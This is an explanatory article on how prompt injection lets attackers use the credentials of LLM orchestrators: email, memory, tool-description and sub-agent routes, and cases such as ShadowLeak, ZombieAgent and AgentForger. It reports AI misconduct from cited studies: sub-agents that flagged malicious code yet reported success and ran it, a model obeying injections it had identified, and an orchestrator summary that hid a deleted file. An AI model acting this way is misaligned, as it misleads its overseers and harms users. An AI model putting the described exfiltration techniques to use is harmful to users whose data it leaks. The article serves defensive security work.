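# Prompt injection and the credentials held by LLM orchestrators

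## What is an LLM orchestrator, and what credentials does it hold?

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. To make one useful for office work, developers wrap it in a program that turns some of its output into actions, such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or sending a payment. An LLM orchestrator is the model and this program together. It plans a task and chooses which tools to call. It reaches each outside service through a connector, a configured link with a credential that lets the orchestrator act there. Many writers call such a system an agent, and the meaning of "orchestrator" also varies. The security company Quarkslab, for instance, uses the term for the surrounding program alone.

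In a prompt injection attack, the attacker puts an instruction into text that the model will read, and the model follows it. A chatbot without tools can then do little more than write something it should not, but an orchestrator can act with whatever rights its credentials carry. The damage therefore depends heavily on which credentials it holds and how the system uses them.

### The tool-call loop

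Suppose a user asks about the weather in New York. The program assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's question and a list of the available tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema of the arguments it accepts. The model responds with a tool call containing the name `get_weather` and the argument "New York". The call has no effect outside the program until the program finds the matching function and sends a request to the weather service with the stored credential. The program then appends the reply, in this case 72°F and partly cloudy skies, to the prompt as text. The model runs again on the longer prompt and either makes another call or writes its answer. The example comes from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of a standard for connectors.

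The model has no memory between runs, so the orchestrator sends it the accumulated history each time. A web page fetched in the second step can still be in the model's input at the ninth, when the model decides whether to send an email.

In the loop, the model supplies a tool name and arguments, and the program supplies the credential and runs the tool. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) traces this process in LangChain, a popular framework for building orchestrators. A parser turns the model's output into a record with a tool name and an input, and a dispatcher looks up the name in a table and runs that tool on the input. The paper places the payment key, the mailbox and the customer-records token on the application's side of the trust boundary, and treats the model as an untrusted parser of text that an attacker may have written.

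In this arrangement the model does not need to see any credentials, but sometimes it does, in some cases by design. A server that has to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping cart, can return an identifier for the model to repeat in its next call. Model Context Protocol warns that if the server does not check who is calling, the identifier itself works as a credential, and it is in the model's context in plain text.

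### Keys, tokens and service accounts

The simplest credential is an API key, a long random string that a service gives to a customer's program. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs.) Keys commonly remain valid until someone revokes them. Developers usually keep them in an environment variable, a configuration file or a secrets manager, a store built to hold them. Some keys give access to everything in an account, but some services also offer narrower ones. The payments company Stripe, for example, offers restricted keys that permit only selected kinds of operation.

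A key suits a program that acts for its owner, but a program that acts for one of many users usually relies on OAuth, a standard that lets a person grant a program limited access without giving it a password. IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021) gives the example of a printing service that needs someone's photos from a photo-sharing site. The photos' owner approves the request after logging in to a server that the photo site trusts, and that server issues the printing service an access token. The token has a scope, which lists the operations it permits, and a lifetime, often an hour or less.

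The server may also issue a refresh token, which the program exchanges for new access tokens so that the user doesn't have to log in again every hour. The program typically keeps an access token in memory or a short-term cache and sends it with every request. It stores the refresh token in its database or the operating system's keychain and sends it only to the server that issued it. A refresh token can remain valid for months, which makes it more useful to a thief than an access token.

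*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) also lets an application obtain access on its own behalf, without a user. Companies often set this up through a service account, an identity that belongs to a program instead of a person. The program may authenticate with a key file on the server or with short-lived tokens that the cloud platform supplies to the machine it runs on. The account's rights stay the same no matter who is using the orchestrator. If the account can read every customer record, so can the orchestrator, even when the employee using it is entitled to see only a few.

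In practice, most of these credentials are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that its holder can use without proving possession of a cryptographic key. A copied token works as well as the original until it expires or someone revokes it. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) describes handing long-lived bearer credentials to tools as the prevailing practice among agent frameworks. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling such access, so they have an interest in that description.

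### The Model Context Protocol

Each pairing of an AI application with a data source used to need its own integration code. In November 2024, Anthropic proposed replacing these custom integrations with a single open protocol (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has since become the usual way to build connectors. On release of the July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month across the project's main developer kits. This is the project's own figure, and it doesn't measure the number of users because automated builds also download software. Amazon's cloud division, Google Cloud and Microsoft all endorsed the release.

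Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three kinds of component: hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the user runs. It coordinates with the model, handles consent and keeps the conversation. The host contains clients, each of which communicates with exactly one server. A server offers tools and carries out calls to them, either on the same machine or across the internet. Before the model can use a tool, a client requests a list of tools from its server, and the host gives the model their names and descriptions.

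The arguments that the model chose and the credential that the program holds travel in the same request. A sample in mcp.directory's *MCP 2026-07-28* has the bearer token in one header line and the name of the tool a few lines below. The server checks the token, then does the work, often with a further credential of its own for the service behind it. One connector can thus involve two secrets in two places. (MCP's authorization rules for remote servers build on OAuth.)

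MCP is designed to isolate servers from one another. A mail server, for example, should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into the database server. But the host gathers context from all the servers, so unless its developers add a barrier, the model reads a stranger's email and a customer's record in the same context.

### Instructions and data in one stream

An LLM reads a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The orchestrator builds that sequence by joining the system prompt, the user's request, the tool descriptions and every tool result so far. Markers show where each part begins and where it came from, but they are tokens in the same sequence. Training can teach a model to give more weight to the user's request than to a web page, but the model's architecture doesn't enforce this.

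Databases had a similar problem, which programmers solved cleanly with parameterised queries. The database parses the command before filling in the outside value, so the value cannot become a command whatever it contains. This depends on a formal grammar that separates commands from values. An orchestrator's instructions are in ordinary language, and so is most of its data. "Please send the contract to Anna by Friday" may be a line in an email that the user wants summarised or an instruction from the user, and a reader can't tell which from the words alone.

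In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing the prompt. Users of early chatbots did this to get around content rules or extract the hidden system prompt. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks that place the instruction in content the model reads while working for someone else. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's system. The paper lists several routes, including publishing a web page that a search may retrieve, planting text in a code repository, and emailing the victim. The instruction can also be hidden in an image, and a short instruction can tell the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

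Greshake and colleagues tried this on Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4-based assistant, which could read whatever page was open in the user's browser. Text on the page that was invisible to human visitors was enough to change the assistant's behaviour. The researchers compared reading untrusted text in such a system to running arbitrary code. Models have changed a great deal since 2023, but they still receive instructions and data together. When the model chooses its actions according to an injected instruction, the orchestrator is hijacked.

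A small laboratory demonstration by Quarkslab compares the two routes. The company built a mock medical assistant with a tool that fetched a patient's history by patient number. At first, a logged-in patient could get someone else's record by asking for it. Quarkslab then added a line to the system prompt limiting the assistant to the current patient, and the plain request failed. The same request succeeded when the testers hid it in a comment in a web file and gave the assistant the file to analyse. The test used one small model from early 2024, and the testers played both attacker and user, so the result doesn't show how often current models would comply. The more lasting lesson is that the tool used the application's own access to the database and never compared the patient number with the person logged in. When Quarkslab added that comparison to the tool's code and restored the original,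 weaker system prompt, the hidden request failed.

### The confused deputy

The flaw in that tool is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story, which Hardy calls nearly true, from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on how customers used the language in a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it a licence to write to files in that directory.

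The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the name of the billing file supplied that name as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The debugging text overwrote the billing records.

Hardy finds a problem with each obvious fix. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in another directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse files in SYSX, but someone might have legitimate access there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then somebody would have to update the compiler for every new sensitive file. Hardy says the underlying problem is that the compiler "serves two masters". It held authority from the user who ran it and from its own licence, and had no way to specify which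 one to use when it opened a file. Such a program is called a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that can be induced to use it on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, unforgeable references that both identify an object and authorise its use. A user who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability for a specific file, and a user with no right to the billing file could not pass one for that file.

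*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for designing secure systems, two of which help explain what went wrong at Tymshare. Under least privilege, every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error. Tymshare's compiler needed to write to one file of its own but had permission to write to the whole directory. Complete mediation requires a check of authority on every access to every object. The operating system did perform a check when the compiler opened the billing file, but it allowed the request because it checked the compiler's rights without considering whose request the compiler was carrying out. Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated part of this problem when they wrote that complete mediation requires a foolproof way to identify the source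 of every request. This is hard to provide for an orchestrator because the source may be a sentence in an email.

### A company assistant with six connectors

As an example, a company might give its staff an assistant with six connectors. The assistant's access set is all the operations that its credentials permit.

| Connector | Credential | Holds private data | Outsiders can write into it | Data can leave through it |
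|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | OAuth tokens for the employee's mailbox | Yes | Yes, by sending a message | Yes, in outgoing messages |
| Documents | OAuth tokens for the employee's files | Yes | No | No |
| Customer database | Service account | Yes | No | No |
| Code repository | OAuth token | Yes | Yes, in issues | Yes, in comments |
| Payments | API key | Yes | No | No |
| Web | None | No | Yes, on any page | Yes, in requests |

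The repository connector covers both private code and a public project, where anyone can file an issue (a bug report or request) and read the comments. The web connector needs no credential and holds nothing confidential, but the address of a web request can contain text that whoever runs the receiving server can read. In real companies, outsiders also share documents and fill in forms that feed the customer database, but the example leaves those routes out.

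Suppose a customer writes to ask for a refund, and an employee tells the assistant to deal with it. The assistant reads the message with the employee's mail token, looks up the order through the service account, issues the refund with the payments key and sends a reply. This ordinary job takes four tool calls and three kinds of credential. From the first call onwards, the model is working with text that a stranger wrote, and the assistant uses the payments key two calls later.

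## How does an injected instruction gain the use of every connector?

In the refund example, a stranger who writes to the company has no account there and no token for any of the six connectors. But if the assistant obeys an instruction in the stranger's message, the stranger can use all six, because the program attaches the right credential to whatever call the model produces.

### What the attacker controls

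In indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls some of the text that the model reads, but doesn't control the orchestrator's code, hold its credentials or set the policy on who may do what. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) similarly assumes that attackers plant text in web pages, documents, emails and API responses, without changing the code or tampering with the model's training. In *When Child Inherits* (2026), a study of agents that create helper agents, the attacker only has to place content somewhere an agent will read it.

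The attacker probably can't see the system prompt or the list of tools, but can guess that an office assistant handles mail and files. If an attempt fails, the attacker can reword the email and send it again.

### One hijack, from email to executed call

Suppose the refund request also contains a hidden instruction to collect the customer list and send it to an outside address. The employee sees only an ordinary complaint and asks the assistant to deal with it. The model reads the whole message, follows the hidden instruction, and produces the second and third calls below.

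| Call | Credential the program attaches | What the service checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the customer's message | Employee's mail token | The token is valid and its scope covers reading | Allowed, and the injected text enters the context |
| Retrieve all customer records | Service account | The account is genuine and may read every record | Allowed |
| Send the records to an outside address | Employee's mail token | The token is valid and its scope covers sending | Allowed |

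The services check who is calling (authentication) and whether that caller may perform the operation (authorization). Both checks give the correct answer, because the caller is the company's assistant and the company granted it these rights. The attacker therefore doesn't have to forge a token or guess a password. Okta, which sells identity software, notes that in EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant had permission for every individual action.

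The services have no information about which sentence led to the call. Siu and colleagues try to define this information. They assume two functions, which real systems can only approximate. One identifies the pieces of the model's input that acted as instructions for a given action, and the other traces each piece to its source. They count an action as the result of indirect prompt injection if at least one of those instructions came from an unauthenticated source and the action doesn't serve the user's objective.

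The definition has to include the user's objective because people often want an assistant to follow a stranger's text. If someone asks for help with a recipe from a website, the assistant should follow "bake at 350°F" even though it comes from an unauthenticated source. The customer's request for a refund is similar. A rule that blocked every outside instruction would stop the assistant from answering customers.

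The framework is less clear about an instruction that changes one detail of a legitimate action. In an example from Siu and colleagues, an assistant ordering ingredients finds text on the recipe page telling it which of the user's payment methods to use. They call this a violation, even though paying for the food serves the user's objective. Yet under their formula for a secure action, an instruction from an unauthenticated source is acceptable whenever the action serves the objective, so this payment would count as secure. The refund task has the same difficulty, because a message that gets the assistant to refund $900 on a $90 order misuses an operation the task needs.

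### The access set and the excess

Let P₁ to P₆ stand for the operations that the six connectors permit. The access set, A, is their union:

A = P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ P₆

(The web connector has no credential, so its set is whatever it can fetch.) If T is the set of operations the current task needs, the excess is A \ T, everything in A that isn't in T. For the refund, T contains reading one message, looking up one order, issuing one refund and sending one reply. The excess contains access to the rest of the mailbox, every other customer's record, the private code and all the documents, as well as issuing any other refund. The excess doesn't help the user during this task, but a hijacked model can use all of it.

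The size of the excess depends on how specifically one describes the operations. If the task needs the operation "issue a refund", the payments key seems to carry little excess. If the task needs only "refund up to $90 on this order", almost everything the key permits is excess. The more specific description is more useful here because the attacker can influence the arguments of a call as well as the choice of tool.

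The orchestrator has more authority than any of its tools. It can read every customer record through the database connector and send those records to anyone through the mail connector, which neither credential permits alone. Okta calls this a composite permission surface, in which individually authorized steps become dangerous in sequence. Separate services used to contain a break-in, since a thief with a salesperson's login for the customer system couldn't open payroll. An agent with access to both systems removes that barrier.

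Even the access set can understate what an attacker may reach, because one permitted operation sometimes opens another system. Many websites let users reset a password through an emailed link, so an attacker who can read a mailbox may be able to take over accounts that have no connector. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* lists credentials among the sensitive contents that common connectors expose, including secrets that programmers have left in source code. According to the same audit, from a company that sells AI security services, a code repository connector may also be able to rerun automated jobs. Those jobs may hold credentials for publishing software or changing live servers.

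### The lethal trifecta and the 45 paths

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three conditions that together let an agent leak data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent that meets all three can read an attacker's instruction, fetch something confidential and send it out. Willison advises people who combine tools from different suppliers to avoid having all three, because no supplier can protect a combination the user has assembled.

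The example assistant's mail, code repository and web connectors each serve as both an entry and an exit, and every connector except the web holds private data. A path has one entry, one private source and one exit, so there are 3 × 5 × 3 = 45 paths.

A single connector can fill all three roles. An attacker's email can arrive in the same mailbox that holds the private messages, and the stolen text can leave in a reply. The repository connector can also fill all three. Willison cites GitHub's official MCP server, which could read issues that strangers had filed, read private repositories and create publicly visible pull requests (proposed changes to code).

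Removing connectors changes the count quickly:

| Connectors | Entries | Private sources | Exits | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 3 | 5 | 3 | 45 |
| All except the web | 2 | 5 | 2 | 20 |
| All except mail | 2 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| Mail, customer database and payments | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Documents, customer database and payments | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The refund task needs mail, the customer database and payments. Limiting the assistant to those connectors eliminates 42 of the 45 paths. The other three run from a customer's message to the mailbox, the customer records or the payment records, and out in a reply. Choosing connectors more carefully can't remove these paths, because the task requires reading a stranger's message, looking something up and writing back.

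These numbers count the possible paths but don't measure how likely each one is to work. They give the same weight to an email that the assistant reads every morning and a web page it may never visit. They also leave out how likely the model is to obey an injected instruction and how much data an exit can carry. An assistant with three paths isn't necessarily fifteen times safer than one with 45, since an attacker needs only one that works.

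The example also leaves out shared documents and web forms, which PromptArmor's audit lists among the entry points for outside text. Counting them raises the total to 5 × 5 × 3 = 75. Some file connectors can create sharing links or invite new readers, which would add a fourth exit and bring the total to 100. Even a search tool labeled "read-only" can send data out, because it sends the query text to whoever runs the search service.

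Two connectors can be enough to leak internal data, even when each looks harmless. In another of PromptArmor's examples, a company connects its assistant to Confluence, which holds internal articles, and Zendesk, which handles support tickets. A customer files a ticket containing an injected instruction, and the model copies an internal article into its public reply.

Willison's trifecta describes data theft. An attacker who wants a false refund or a deleted folder needs only a way to inject an instruction and an operation that does the harm. The attacker doesn't need a way to send data out and may not need access to private data. PromptArmor replaces external communication with a broader category, downstream actions, which includes changes to internal systems. The 45 paths don't include such changes.

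### Two meanings of "confused deputy"

In Hardy's original example of a "confused deputy", a compiler used its own permissions to overwrite a file that its user was not allowed to change. Writers on LLM security now apply the term to two different situations, and a remedy for one can fail completely against the other.

In the insider case, a legitimate user obtains more than their own rights. Siu and colleagues define the confused deputy this way. They represent permissions as a set R of pairs, where (a, b) ∈ R means that a may access b. A confused deputy attack occurs when a logged-in user starts a task that reaches a resource, and

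(user, resource) ∉ R but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

Their example is an employee who asks an assistant to show everyone's salaries. The employee can't open the personnel database, but the assistant can, because it performs administrative work there. If it answers, it has used its own access rights when it should have used the employee's. The service account in the six-connector example creates the same risk, even without injected text.

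In the outsider case, a stranger's text steers an agent that serves an authorized user. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) uses "confused deputy" in this sense. The stranger never logs in, and the user may have every right to the data the agent fetches. Siu and colleagues would classify this as indirect prompt injection.

Checking each request against the logged-in user's rights stops the insider, but it doesn't stop an email that hijacks an assistant working for the head of personnel, who is entitled to read the salaries. The check that Quarkslab added to its medical assistant worked because a patient may see only one record. The same injected request would have passed in the session of a doctor with access to all the records.

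### Hijacking through sub-agents

Many orchestrators divide a task among sub-agents, each of which is a model with its own prompt and a small set of tools. The sub-agent that reads web pages needn't have the payments key, but this separation falls short of least privilege because an instruction on a web page can still lead to the key's use. The sub-agent reports back in ordinary text, and the orchestrator uses the report to choose the next step. If the report contains an instruction that the web reader lacks the access to carry out, the orchestrator can assign the work to a sub-agent that has that access. Triedman and colleagues compare this to laundering, because the attacker's request arrives as the output of a trusted component.

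Researchers tested such an attack on three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with four OpenAI and Google models from 2024. A user asked the system to open a web page or a file. The content was written to look like an error report, with a false message that the file had to be run in order to be read. To get past the apparent error, the orchestrator passed the file to the sub-agent that executes code. The file held a short program that would have given the attacker remote control of the computer. The researchers varied the style of the error and the wording of the user's request, and ran each combination ten times.

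In the main web-page test, the five set-ups ran the malicious program in 45% to 64% of trials on average, while older injection templates succeeded in at most 1%. The range is approximate, because the paper's results for individual models give somewhat higher simple averages for four of the five set-ups. GPT-4o never ran such code when a user asked for it outright, but systems built on it did so in 58% to 90% of trials in the web-page test, depending on the set-up. A refusal by one component didn't reliably protect the whole system. In several runs, a coding sub-agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the code.

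These models are now old, and their success rates are weak evidence about current ones. But the attack's route doesn't depend on a particular model, and *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar one in a system with access control. The system's orchestrator directed two sub-agents, one that queried a staff database and one that sent email. The database had a public table and a private table containing social security numbers. When an ordinary employee used the system, the database agent couldn't retrieve or even detect the private table.

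The attacker, who lacked access to the private table, planted an instruction in a text field of the public one. The instruction had no effect until someone with higher privileges asked an innocent question, such as which department a colleague worked in. The database agent then read the planted text while using that person's access rights. It retrieved the numbers and passed them to the orchestrator with a request to send them on, and the orchestrator told the email agent to do so. The access control worked as designed, but it could not stop this outsider attack because the person asking the question was entitled to the data.

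Naik and colleagues ran ten attacks in two versions, with five user questions and three database sizes, and repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs per model. They counted a run as successful only if the correct data reached the attacker's address. They then divided runs by successes to estimate how many queries an attacker would have to wait for a leak. GPT-4.1 mini leaked about once every 4 to 9 queries, Gemini 2.5 Flash once every 9 to 20, and GPT-4.1 once every 17 to 56. OpenAI's o4-mini leaked once every 500 queries in one setting and never in the other five. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked data in this set-up. It did occasionally in a variant without the email agent, where the attacker's goal was to copy the private data into the public table, but at most about once every 78 queries.

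Naik and colleagues calculate that even if an attack succeeds only once in 500 queries, a company of 100 people could lose its data within five days. This assumes each person makes about one query a day that both touches the planted text and runs with rights to the private table, which would be a lot for most companies.

Another test shows why a strong orchestrator can't compensate for a weak sub-agent. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini running the sub-agents, the system leaked once every 6 to 16 queries. GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the planted instruction before passing it up, so the orchestrator never received the suspicious wording it might have recognised. With the roles reversed, the attack failed completely in four of six settings, and its highest success rate was one in 84.

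Other studies describe further ways a hijack can spread. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that injected instructions passed between agents succeeded 31% of the time in its tests. Attacks that corrupted the orchestrator succeeded 28% of the time but did the most damage per success, because one compromised agent caused the whole system to fail. *When Child Inherits* describes how new sub-agents can inherit memory containing the attacker's text.

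Asking a second agent to check the first one's work doesn't necessarily help if both read the same page. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which a user wanted a summary of programming advice from a page that also contained an instruction to delete a file. One sub-agent fetched the page and deleted the file. Another, assigned to verify the result, fetched the page independently, confirmed the headings and carried out the same deletion. The orchestrator accepted both reports and gave the user a summary that didn't mention the missing file. This is a single run, so it doesn't show how often the failure happens.

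### Poisoned tool descriptions

The attacker's text can also arrive before a task begins, in the tool descriptions that an MCP server supplies. Hiding an instruction in one of these descriptions is called tool poisoning, a term that *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark for such attacks, credits to the security company Invariant Labs. *MCPTox* notes that a poisoned description can redirect other, trustworthy tools. For instance, a weather tool's description might present reading a private file as a necessary step before any other tool runs. *MCP-ITP* (2026) treats tool poisoning as a special form of indirect prompt injection that takes effect when the server registers its tools, before the model has called any of them.

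Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, assume an attacker who publishes a malicious server and waits for the victim to install it alongside legitimate ones. The attacker controls the server's code but not the orchestrator's, and can write to three places in the model's context: the tool's description, the descriptions of its arguments, and the results it returns. If the victim runs the server on their own machine, its code may be able to do harm directly, without injection. Poisoning is still useful because it can make the orchestrator use the other connectors, whose credentials the malicious server doesn't have.

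Shaikh and Montaruli tested 45 attack scenarios on 18 models and 12 frameworks, using tools that really ran and a separate server that recorded any stolen data. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of tests overall, with rates from 0.4% to 49.7% depending on the model. These successes include quite different outcomes. In about two-thirds of them, the strongest evidence was that the system had dispatched the attacker's tool call. The researchers confirmed that a secret had arrived in 12.1% of the successes, or roughly 3% of all tests. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified an instruction as a prompt injection and then carried it out anyway.

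An injected instruction can also enter through a skill, which is a package of written instructions that a user installs to teach an orchestrator a particular kind of task. According to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026), the text of a skill goes straight into the model's context, and its effect depends on the rest of the conversation. Because a skill is supposed to influence the model's behaviour, an attacker doesn't need to disguise malicious instructions as data.

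Ox Security, a software security vendor, analysed 542,207 open-source components from public collections between July and October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 22% of the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% ran code on installation or import. Of the flagged skills, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, 0% ran code on installation or import, and 44% contained instructions to send data out.

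These are percentages of flagged components, so they don't show how common poisoned servers are overall. If Ox had flagged one server in a thousand, 22% of those would be about one in 4,500 of all servers. The figures do suggest that attackers who target these ecosystems often use text where they would once have used malicious code. A scanner that looks only for dangerous code would miss some of the flagged components. Ox also reports that 67% of the servers ran on publisher-controlled infrastructure, where customers can't verify the code.

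### Poisoned memory

Many orchestrators keep notes between conversations, such as a user's preferences or a summary of earlier work. An injected instruction that gets into those notes can outlast the conversation it arrived in. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An assistant without memory might leak one invoice, but one that stores the claim as a preference may forward every invoice from then on, long after the email has left the model's context.

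Their benchmark separates this process into stages. After each session, the memory system updates its stored memory using the record of that session. Before the next session, it retrieves whatever seems relevant to the user's new request and adds it to the prompt. The attacker's only action is to append text to one tool result in one session. The researchers then check whether the instruction was stored, whether a later session retrieved it, and whether the agent acted on it. They don't count the session in which the text first appeared, so any success they measure came through memory.

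Memory can also copy the attacker's text. In the simplest case, the original note stays in memory and the system retrieves it again. But when an agent acts on the note, it produces a new session record, and the memory system may copy the instruction from that record into more notes. Deleting the original note would then leave the copies in place.

Yang and colleagues built 155 task sequences covering office work, travel, banking and chat, and tested five open-source memory systems. All five were susceptible, but to very different degrees. Tailoring the planted text to a particular memory system raised the attack's success by about 2% to 31%. Some sequences used one memory across different kinds of work, as an office assistant would when it reads a web page on Monday and handles a payment on Thursday.

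*Hidden in Memory* (2026) calls this kind of delayed attack sleeper memory poisoning. The only harmful tool call in the first session is the one that writes the memory, but the stored text may later influence how the agent handles files, runs code or uses its tools. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover such attacks.

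Memory also complicates the path count, because the entry and the exit no longer have to be available at the same time. An employee might disconnect the web and the code repository, start a new conversation, and ask the assistant to prepare and send an invoice to a known customer. Nobody outside the company has written anything in that conversation, but the assistant may still retrieve a forwarding "preference" that a stranger planted in memory a month earlier, and it has the mail token needed to comply.

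## What can an attacker do without taking the credentials?

In the invoice example, the stranger who planted the forwarding "preference" never obtains the employee's mail token. An attacker who can steer the orchestrator may not need a copy of the token.

Between June 2025 and June 2026, security companies reported three attacks on ChatGPT that worked without taking a connector's token out of OpenAI's systems. All three were researchers' demonstrations. A fourth case, in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, involves a setting that can let one employee use another's access, even without injected text.

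### ShadowLeak

Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that OpenAI launched in February 2025, reads sources for five to thirty minutes and then writes a report. A user who connects it to Gmail can have it read private mail and the open web in the same task. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack that exploits this combination. Radware is a security company that sells a product for protecting AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

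The attacker emails the victim a message with instructions hidden in its formatting. Nothing happens until the victim asks for research on the day's mail. Deep Research then reads the attacker's message along with the rest, takes an employee's name and home address from another email, and sends them to the attacker's server by opening a URL that contains them.

The only credential involved was the Gmail token, which Deep Research used to read mail, as the victim had asked. Deep Research sent the data out through its built-in browser.

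The attack failed at first. Deep Research recognised a plain request to send personal data as malicious, and it tended to search the web for a suspicious address instead of opening it. The researchers kept revising the email, using the parts of its reasoning that the model displayed, until the attack succeeded every time in repeated tests, though Radware doesn't say how many it ran. Attackers can rehearse the same way on their own accounts, so a model's refusal of early versions of an email is weak evidence that it will refuse the final one.

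Earlier attacks on assistants, such as EchoLeak, typically placed an image in the assistant's answer. The user's browser then fetched the image, sending the stolen data out in the image's address. A company could see that request on its network, and OpenAI allowed images only from a limited set of sites. In ShadowLeak, the request came from OpenAI's servers, so the company's web filters and laptop monitoring software could not inspect it. Radware found no comparable limit on the sites that Deep Research could open.

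Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and marked it resolved on September 3. Radware published its account on September 18.

### ZombieAgent

According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, OpenAI responded to attacks of this kind by forbidding ChatGPT to alter web addresses. ChatGPT could then open an address only exactly as it had received it, even when told to add something. An email could still direct ChatGPT to the attacker's server, but ChatGPT couldn't attach an employee's name to the request.

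On September 26, eight days after publishing ShadowLeak, Radware reported a variant that worked within this rule. The attacker's email supplied a set of complete addresses, and ChatGPT opened some of them, unaltered, in an order that spelled out the stolen text. If an email supplies *n* addresses, each request can convey up to log₂ *n* bits. With 32 addresses, that is five bits, enough to identify a letter of the alphabet.

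OpenAI's rule did make the leak much slower, which protected large files better than short secrets. ShadowLeak could send a name and address in one request, while the variant needed about one request per character. At that rate, leaking 50 characters about each of 10,000 customers would take half a million requests, but leaking a six-digit login code would take six.

Radware also made the attack persist from one conversation to the next. Under OpenAI's restrictions, a chat that had used a connector couldn't then use ChatGPT's memory, and ChatGPT couldn't open an attacker's web address stored in memory. But a chat could still read the memory first and use a connector afterwards. The researchers prepared a file that, once the user shared it with ChatGPT, planted a note in memory with instructions to look for a particular email and follow it before answering any message. The web addresses were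 in the email rather than the note, and ChatGPT read the email through the Gmail connector, so the restriction on stored addresses didn't apply. After that, every message from the user set off the leak again.

A planted note could do harm without sending anything out. In one test, the researchers altered a user's stored medical history, and ChatGPT gave harmful advice based on the false version. In another test, the attack did send data out. It collected email addresses from the victim's inbox so that the attacker's server could send the same malicious message to each address.

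The testing platform that handles OpenAI's vulnerability reports reproduced the attack within four days. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on December 16, 81 days after the first report. Radware doesn't say what the fix changed. *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, a summary on the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that OpenAI restricted which links ChatGPT will open from emails.

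### Blocking one exit at a time

ShadowLeak and the email version of ZombieAgent got in the same way, could reach the same private data, and sent it out in a web request to the attacker's server. OpenAI's first fix blocked one way of putting data into that request, and *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reports that Radware found another with only modest effort.

If a rule restricts how a web address is built, the model still controls other features of the request, such as which page it requests, when, and how often. Any of these can carry information to someone watching the server. Limiting which servers the model can reach (egress control) addresses the problem more directly, because an attacker learns nothing from requests that never reach a server they can observe.

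For the company assistant with six connectors, a ban on altering web addresses would remove none of the 45 paths, because data could still leave through the web, though more slowly. If the company could close the web exit completely while still letting the assistant read pages, 30 paths (3 × 5 × 2) would remain, because data could still leave in emails and repository comments.

OpenAI had a reason to start with a narrow rule, since Deep Research exists to open pages the user hasn't chosen in advance, and a short list of approved sites would defeat much of its purpose. But an attacker can still look for a route that the narrow rule doesn't cover.

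### AgentForger

The attacks on Gmail worked only after the victim asked ChatGPT for something. In 2026, the AI security company Zenity found an attack, which it called AgentForger, that creates a new agent in the victim's account. The agent needs no further requests from the victim.

The target was Workspace Agents, an OpenAI product for building agents that act in services such as Outlook, Slack and Google Drive and can run on a schedule. The user describes the agent in ordinary language to a builder, which is itself an orchestrator. The builder chooses the connectors, writes the agent's instructions and sets the rules for when the agent must ask permission.

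Zenity Labs found that the builder's web page accepted an opening instruction in its URL and carried it out as soon as the page loaded. This is a form of cross-site request forgery, a flaw much older than language models. Usually, a user who is logged in to a website clicks an attacker's link, and the site performs the action in the link as though the user had requested it. Here, the link led to a genuine ChatGPT page and contained a paragraph of instructions to an orchestrator.

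One click was enough for the builder to do the following:

1. It created an agent and attached services that the victim had connected to ChatGPT earlier. Because those connections already existed, no new consent screen appeared.
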